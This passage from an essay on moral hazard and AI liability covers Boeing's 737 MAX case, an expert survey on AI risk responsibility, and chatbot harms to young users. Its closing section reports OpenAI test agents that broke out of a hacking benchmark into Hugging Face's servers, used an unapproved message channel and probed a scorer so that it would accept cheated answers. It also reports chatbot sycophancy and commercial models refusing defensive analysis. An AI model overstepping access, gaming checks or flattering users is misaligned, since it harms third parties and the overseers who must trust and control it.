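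Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the Justice Department stopped seeking a conviction and made a new deal worth $1.1 billion. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance programmes. *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit the company. More than 60 families supported the deal, according to Boeing's lawyer, while 31 asked an appeals court to revive the case.

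O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He said the law did not let him refuse to dismiss it just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Civil claims continue, and in August 2026 Boeing was about to face a third jury trial over damages for the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

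The $243.6 million fine was little more than 1% of what the grounding had already cost Boeing, so it gave the company almost no additional reason to take care. Penalties for individuals might have had more effect, but there were few. Muilenburg paid $1 million in 2022 to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

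## A survey of 272 experts on who is exposed to AI risks and who should reduce them

The 737 MAX case left little doubt about which company could have prevented the crashes. Harm from AI usually involves more parties, such as the developer that trains a model, the cloud company that runs it, the business that builds it into a product, and the user who types the harmful request. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts which of these parties should reduce the risks and which are exposed to them.

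### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without learning who gave which answer. The panel first answered in September 2025. In October and November, panellists saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments and could revise their own ratings. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting eminent colleagues sway the rest. Some panellists changed their ratings after reading the comments, and others did not. The survey form came filled in with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

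The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, panellists rated seven kinds of actor on two five-point scales. The actors were general-purpose AI developers, developers of specialised systems, deployers, infrastructure providers (which supply computing power or data), governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects even if they never use it). One scale measured vulnerability, meaning how exposed an actor is to the risk and how badly the harm would hurt it. The other measured responsibility, from "not at all" to "primarily" responsible.

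Ratings met the basic test for consensus if at least 90% of them fell within one point of the median. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% of ratings to match the median exactly, but a supplement gives that figure as 50%, and the charts use only the basic test. That test can be easy to meet, because when the median is 4, answers of "moderately", "highly" and "extremely" all count as agreement.

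### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The panel rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, with median scores of 4 to 5. It gave the affected public a responsibility score of only 2 to 3 for most risks. General-purpose developers scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and 3 to 4 for vulnerability, because a harmful product could lead to lawsuits, damage their reputation and prompt tighter regulation. Governance actors also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Infrastructure providers were the least vulnerable, at about 2 for most risks, though the panel considered them more vulnerable to a few, such as cyberattacks and environmental harm.

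Panellists agreed most about who was most vulnerable. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. This gap is more striking because the basic test for consensus is stricter at a median of 5, where only two answers count as agreement, than at a median of 3, where three do.

A developer's vulnerability score reflects how badly harm would hurt the developer, whereas its borne share is how much of everyone else's loss it would pay for. A small Texas driller could lose everything in a spill, and so deserve a 5, while paying for only a tenth of the damage. One panellist described an extreme case in which a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI that might also cause human extinction, after which nobody could hold it liable. The same panellist pointed out that a developer's employees are in danger from every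 other developer's recklessness. That gives them a personal stake in safety, a little like a pilot's, but no control over the other companies.

### The estimates of catastrophe

Panellists also estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

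| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under current practice | With practical mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practice. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The researchers warn against adding the figures because the categories overlap, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

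It is hard to know whether panellists were picturing a single disaster when they gave these numbers or adding up ordinary losses, which would be answering a different question. The financial threshold of $100 billion is roughly what Fukushima cost, excluding the dismantling of the reactors, but losses can also reach it gradually. One panellist thought AI scams had already passed the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because that comes to $100 billion over five years. Another complained that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe, even if society was flourishing.

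The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

The difference between the two columns matters more for moral hazard than the numbers in either one. If cost-effective precautions could nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe and nobody is taking them, somebody is taking too little care. But panellists had to assume that the efforts were cost-effective, and the survey did not specify what they were. One person may have imagined better security at AI companies and another an international treaty. The drop shows that experts think the risks can be reduced, but not which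 precautions, if any, developers have neglected.

### What the ratings can support

The responsibility score combines an actor's capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address a risk), its obligation (whether it should take the lead), and its causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). A government might score 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, and a developer might get the same score because it built the model. Neither score measures what prevention would cost, so the survey cannot show who is best placed to reduce a risk, if that means who could do so most cheaply. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should, or ask which measures would work.

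MIT Sloan quotes Slattery as saying that "those best positioned to reduce AI risks" are not those most likely to suffer from them. He may well be right, but the ratings show only that experts think developers and governments ought to lead. The researchers describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle, and much of the agreement must also rest on values.

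The way panellists were recruited also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried about them than experts who don't take part.

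Panellists also rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who study a risk may be inclined to think it serious, though not always. Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th for severity in the specialists' ratings, but eighth when the whole panel chose its top three concerns from all 24 risks.

Few panellists worked for the parties that the panel held most responsible for reducing AI risks. Of the 227 whose type of employer the study lists, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Four fifths of the panel came from North America or Europe. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or the analysis. There is no sign that the bank steered the panel,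 though as a user of AI it might welcome the conclusion that developers should do more.

The survey's most important limitation for studying moral hazard is that it did not observe anybody's behaviour. A developer rated 5 for responsibility and 3 for vulnerability might be careless or extremely careful. The researchers next plan to compare expert advice with the public documents of AI developers and large companies. That would be useful, but nobody could have learned about Boeing's ten-second simulator test from its public documents.

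### Why the panel looked to developers

Panellists who put most of the responsibility on developers pointed out that everyone else has to work with the developers' choices. A developer decides how a model works and sets its defaults, and a deployer then has to build on the result. One panellist compared AI companies to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene. A similar argument supports making platforms remove fraudulent advertisements.

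The argument is especially convincing when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model has learned to deceive its users, a deployer can restrict what it does or stop using it, but cannot retrain it. One panellist similarly said that developers of specialised biology models are uniquely placed to limit the models' use for weapons.

For other risks, some panellists dissented. One argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy, because they decide what data to send to a model, how long to keep it and who can see it. Another thought it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for security, which depends on the whole system around the model. A third said that when a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, the company, rather than the chatbot's developer, should look after those workers, just as nobody expects solar panel makers to look after coal miners.

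One panellist held users more responsible than developers, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would eventually make only blunt knives and criminals would use clubs instead. The analogy works for a tool whose dangerous uses look exactly like its ordinary ones, but less well when the manufacturer can refuse the few customers who say they plan a crime, as an AI developer sometimes can.

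### The case for defences elsewhere

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were not on the panel, share the dissenters' view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, in the places where an attacker tries to do harm. They had already made the point in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of a persuasive email that could be used for either marketing or fraud.

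An attacker might use AI to steal passwords from a company's staff by searching social media for employees, picking the ones who reveal most about themselves, and sending each a personalised email with a link to a fake login page. None of these tasks is harmful in itself. Only the attacker's program connects them, so a model that writes one of the emails has no information showing that the email is part of a crime. A developer could make the model refuse to write persuasive emails, but that would mostly stop honest people. The developer could instead let the model examine users' files to infer their intentions, but then the model would hold a lot of private information that somebody could steal.

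Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff who know what to look for. They would deal with biological weapons mainly by controlling materials and equipment, and with hacking by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. AI can help with much of this. They even think the main protection against a model with the wrong goals lies in downstream defences, because those that stop a human attacker would also obstruct a machine.

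This reasoning is strong for requests that are nearly always innocent, but weaker when the request itself reveals the danger, such as one asking how to make a nerve agent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of controls on models argue that developers can stop certain harmful outputs most efficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards in a model can deter casual attackers and reduce harmful or biased answers, but they object to treating such safeguards as the main defence.

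A determined attacker can also switch to another model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, are only months behind the best closed ones. Even if every leading developer prevented its model from helping hackers, they might get that help from an open model a few months later. British fraudsters could similarly switch to foreign accounts when the refund rule covered only domestic ones.

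But a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The two sides therefore disagree less about cybersecurity than it first appears. Both see a role for developers in delaying attackers while hospitals, schools and power companies repair their systems.

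Downstream defences also change the incentives, because the party taking the precaution is itself exposed. A hospital that secures its computers protects itself, but it still won't take full care, because patients bear part of the harm if an attack closes the emergency department. It may also lack the money or staff. Kroll and colleagues agree that safety depends on the whole system rather than the model, but warn that many current approaches end up shifting responsibility to front-line developers or consumers.

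However, one party can pay for a precaution that another takes. A developer could contribute to hospitals' security, just as British banks want technology companies to help pay for fraud prevention. To make developers pay for harm, someone must trace it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when a vehicle fails, people can usually blame the product and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, while researchers still dispute what harm social media has done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. By that reasoning, a developer would bear a much smaller share of the harm from false information than from a self-driving car crash, even if the total harm were the same.

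### When everyone is responsible

The panel also gave deployers, infrastructure providers and users some responsibility for many risks. This could help, because one party's safeguard may catch what another's misses. But Saeri and colleagues worry about an "accountability sink", a term they take from a 2024 book by Dan Davies, in which nobody holds responsibility because many parties share it.

In the earlier model of care, this happens when each party bears a small share of the losses. Each may then gain too little from a precaution to pay for it alone, as with reactor owners inspecting one another's plants. If five companies would each pay a fifth of any losses, none would buy a $1 million safety check alone unless it prevented more than $5 million of expected harm.

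Responsibility can also disappear because each company assumes that another has done the work. One panellist described developers who switch on a cloud provider's bias-detection tool and trust it to work. Suppose a bank uses the resulting system to assess loans, and it unfairly rejects a woman's application. The bank relied on the developer, the developer relied on the cloud provider, and the cloud provider never saw the application. She would struggle to show which company had been careless, and all three know that. Nobody takes enough of the blame, unlike in a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes too much.

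The survey cannot show how often this happens, and its scale may make responsibility look more widely shared than panellists thought it was, because they could call several of the seven actors "primarily" responsible for the same risk. Panellists may also have given both developers and governments high scores for doing different jobs. One panellist, who rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for fraud, said that blaming them for AI risks was like blaming judges for crime. On this view, a developer should make its product safe and a regulator should make sure that it does. If most panellists meant something similar, they were describing a division of labour, which is less likely to leave a risk unaddressed than two parties sharing one job.

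Saeri and colleagues think developers and governments could still fail together, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. They want developers and governments to keep primary responsibility, with everyone else adding further protection. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify which precautions each party owes. Britain's refund rule was more specific, because each bank knew it would pay half of the refund.

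Downstream defence is especially vulnerable to this problem because so many organisations have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing these things well. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier to organise, and they think this is one reason it appeals to policymakers even where it would work less well.

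## Chatbots and young or distressed users

OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the product, so when ChatGPT harms a user, it is clearer which company could have prevented the harm than when a cloud provider, a developer and a bank each do part of the work. But unlike an airline passenger, a chatbot's user influences what happens by choosing what to type and when to stop, and a child's parents may be able to step in. Companies rely on this when they argue that users and families share control, an argument that is hardest to accept when the user is eleven years old or is thinking about suicide.

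### How many young people confide in chatbots

Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Among those who used AI every day, half had used it as a companion (Infobae, *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026). The samples in 14 of the countries were not random, so these percentages are only a rough guide. About 93% of respondents had a close friend they saw in person, so chatbots had not replaced friends for most of them.

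American children often start using chatbots before the companies' rules allow. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, according to a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published in October 2026. Even among 9-year-olds, the figure was 36%, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Much of this use is probably mundane, as only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

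*Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a separate survey of about 5,500 American schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. More than half turned to chatbots when they were sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and those who did were more likely to have poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports a similar finding from Gallup, whose researchers calculated that companion users had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely, after adjusting for other factors. If a quarter of other young people were very lonely, about 36% of companion users would be, so the gap is smaller than 70% sounds.

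Neither survey shows whether chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to chatbots. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks both happen. She and her colleagues are finding that children aged about 11 to 14 who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. Following the same children is better than questioning them once, but a child whose friendships are already failing might seek out a chatbot and might have become lonelier even without it.

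### Design choices that affect the risk

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings or comparisons of answers, which makes the chatbots more likely to produce the kind of answer people preferred. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so a chatbot can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Companies ordinarily learn that a product is bad from unhappy customers. But a man who believes his neighbours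 are spying on him may give a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees with him, and training on his ratings would make the chatbot more dangerous for people like him.

Memory lets a chatbot bring up what a user told it weeks ago, which can deepen an unhealthy attachment, but it could also reveal a decline that no single message shows. Safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

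The company also decides what its software should do when it detects a crisis, such as offer a helpline, end the conversation or alert somebody. Adam Raine's parents, whose lawsuit against OpenAI is described below, allege that OpenAI could end conversations automatically and did so for requests for copyrighted material, but not for self-harm. Ending the chat isn't obviously safer, since it may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Alerting a parent can also do harm if the parent is causing the distress.

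| Design choice | What the company can do | What a user or parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | Change which answers training rewards, and test the result on conversations with vulnerable users | Ask for blunter answers |
| Memory | Decide what to store and whether to look for warning signs across chats | Switch it off or delete what it holds |
| Long conversations | Test safeguards over hundreds of messages, or interrupt the chat | Take breaks or set time limits |
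| Crisis response | Set what triggers a helpline message, a human review or an alert | Link a child's account to receive alerts |
| Age checks | Estimate ages from behaviour, or ask for proof | Give a true date of birth and supervise the device |

When a business builds a companion app on another company's model, it usually controls the app's memory and age checks, while the model's developer still controls most of the training.

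### What families can realistically do

Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 American teenagers who use chatbots and 1,000 parents of such teenagers. Of the parents, 88% said they were responsible for their teenager's safety with chatbots, and only 43% said the companies were. The institute's members include large technology companies, which have an interest in that result, but even fewer of the teenagers, 32%, held the companies responsible.

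Parents can feel responsible for a child's chatbot use without having much control over it. Most teenagers in the survey said they would let a parent check their chat history, and a parent who does so may learn something important. But few parents can read months of conversations, and a teenager can open another account. No parent can find out how a model behaves after 300 messages, or make the company retrain it. The company's software already processes every message, so it can look for signs of danger with far less effort than millions of parents can. But parents may notice that a child has stopped eating or seeing friends, and they can take the child to a doctor.

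Family controls also don't protect adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight early cases against OpenAI, only two of which involved minors. The people who died in the other cases were 23, 26 and 48. Adults are normally free to take risks, but someone in a suicidal crisis or losing touch with reality is badly placed to judge when to stop talking to a chatbot. For a similar reason, Britain's bank refund rule exempts vulnerable customers from its standard of caution.

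### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

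Much in the families' lawsuits depended on whether the chatbot was legally a product. American law holds manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, but generally does not apply strict liability to services. If the chatbot was a product, a family could focus on its design instead of having to prove negligence.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, and lawyers have described her ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both are partly right. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including poor age checks, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. However, she was deciding only whether the case could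 continue, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She did not find that chatbot output has no protection. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court reviewed either ruling.

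### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

California's law on defective design suits a case where much of what the company did is hidden. Once a family shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer, which has the records, may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But this applies only if ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it a service.

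OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on the output as their only source of truth, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

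The argument about causation is serious, because suicide rarely has a single cause and a court would have to decide whether a differently designed chatbot would have changed the outcome. The argument about misuse is much weaker. The terms of service are unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager, and OpenAI plainly expected such conversations, because it had trained ChatGPT to respond to them. The hundred referrals help both sides, because they show a safeguard operating but also suggest that the system detected danger many times and the conversations continued.

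In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case against OpenAI with 11 others. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a single judge could take them over, and did not rule on fault. Combining cases avoids arguing the same points 12 times, but it can delay a family whose case was further along.

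### What the courts have not settled

By the end of 2025, families and users had brought at least 10 suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). A tracker cited in FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, although these include other harms, such as bad medical advice. Among state governments, Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

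In October 2026, OpenAI again disputed that ChatGPT is a product, this time in a Florida case about victims who were not the chatbot's users (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

The free-speech question is also unresolved. FIRE, an American free-speech group, cites a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms while relying on a reference book. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it thought liability would deter people from writing about practical subjects. FIRE fears that broad liability would similarly make developers withhold useful answers about health or home repairs. Users would lose most from this. But FIRE accepts that a chatbot acting as a companion may raise different issues from one supplying information. Unlike a reference book, a companion chatbot can remember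 a user's troubles and encourage the user to keep talking.

The social media cases are the closest guide to how a court might separate design from speech. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, finding enough evidence that design features had hurt the plaintiff regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction will be harder to draw for chatbots, because sycophancy consists of what the chatbot writes, whereas endless scrolling is easy to separate from the videos it displays.

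### Which pressure produced the safeguards

Companies had some safeguards before the first lawsuits. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to suggest sources of help. Companies added many more safeguards in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Lawsuits, laws and investigations | Company safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a changed model for minors and a notice after an hour's use |
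| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue (26th) | OpenAI adds break reminders (4th) and publishes further plans (26th) |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors (11th) | OpenAI introduces parental controls and distress alerts (29th) |
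| October 2025 | California enacts a companion-chatbot law (13th), and senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s from 25 November (29th) |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Garcia's case settles | OpenAI begins estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour |

Several safeguards came very soon after a lawsuit. OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), but it is unlikely to have worked them out in one day, and ChatGPT's break reminders had appeared three weeks earlier. Character.AI's strictest measure came a year after Garcia sued, two weeks after California passed its law and one day after the senators announced their bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but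 it was still fighting lawsuits, so it had reasons not to say that the lawsuits had influenced its decision.

Publicity and political pressure can bring quick changes without a family suing over a death. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. About two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

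Yet the lawsuits generated much of the publicity. Complaints quoted private conversations that outsiders would not otherwise have seen, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate in September 2025. In moral hazard terms, the suits made hidden action more visible and raised the share of the harm that companies expected to pay for. The added visibility may have had the larger effect, because when OpenAI and Character Technologies introduced these safeguards, no court had ordered either company to pay damages over a user's death.

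The company can probably still expect to pay for only a small share of the harm. If a missing safeguard led to 100 deaths, 20 families found the conversations and sued, and half of those families recovered their full losses, the company would pay for a tenth of the harm. Chat logs make this kind of injury easier to trace than most, but only if somebody thinks to look and can get into the account.

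Safeguards can also make a chatbot less appealing to other users. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raines sued, but relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month later. Altman said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He may be right, but those people greatly outnumber the users in danger, so a company that judges a safeguard by average satisfaction will tend to undervalue it.

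Laws can require some precautions regardless of what a company expects to pay. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California requires similar procedures and also requires companies to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The reminder rule applies only if the company knows the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. California also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

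### How well the safeguards work

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model Raine had used. OpenAI wrote the tests and defined the desired behaviour, and the clinicians often disagreed about what counted as a good answer. Because the conversations were deliberately difficult, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But OpenAI estimated that more than a million people, 0.15% of its weekly users, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

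In an independent study, a team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions clinicians considered most dangerous, but their responses to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. The study, published on the day the Raines sued, tested older models. Because the team asked each question on its own, the study could not detect safeguards failing late in a long conversation.

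Age limits have the clearest record of failure, since Common Sense Media found many 9-year-olds using chatbots. Its survey covered many products, however, and does not show whether OpenAI's newer age estimates have reduced children's use. Parental controls are easy to avoid. A Washington Post columnist who tried ChatGPT's in October 2025 got around them within minutes.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after most of these safeguards were in place. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, say that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). ChatGPT's parental alerts were designed for parents who had linked their account to their child's. If the Habibs had done so, the detection system may have failed. If they had not,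 the case shows that a safeguard gives little protection when parents must first know that they need it.

From July 2027, California will require companion-chatbot companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. A rising number could mean that detection has improved or that more users are in distress, so researchers will also need to know what happened to the users afterwards.

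## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Unlike ChatGPT's users, who chose to use it, Hugging Face had no part in the experiment that harmed it. Its position was much like that of a family living beside an oil well, although Hugging Face had a security team.

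### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that stop its public products from hacking. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, said the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

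The models were working as agents, taking many steps on their own. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had got by cheating. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

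The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The known damage was mild for an intrusion this deep, mostly because the agents had such limited aims.

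### Who knew what

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unapproved message channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide the test can continue | |
| 5 July | Security staff investigate an outage, make repairs and let testing resume | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know about the attack | Agents enter its systems over a weekend, and it then detects and stops them |
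| 16 July | | Announces the attack, having told law enforcement, but does not know whose model it was |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert leads it to agents inside its own systems | |
| 20 July | Asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, and realises that its models were the attackers | Has already cancelled the credentials |
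| 21 July | Announces its responsibility | |

The exchange about the credentials comes from the programmer Willison's (2026) timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the agents in OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had by then stopped the attack and published an account of it. In a lawsuit, the state of California says that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert came first and the link to Hugging Face came a day later.

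Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards that could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasive email posed the same difficulty, since the text alone did not show its purpose.

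Even with this analysis, Hugging Face could not identify the model. Investigators might have traced it eventually, but OpenAI's announcement identified it within days. A developer that nobody can identify pays for none of the victim's loss, whatever the law says, so any compensation for Hugging Face depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to come forward.

### Other victims and other developers

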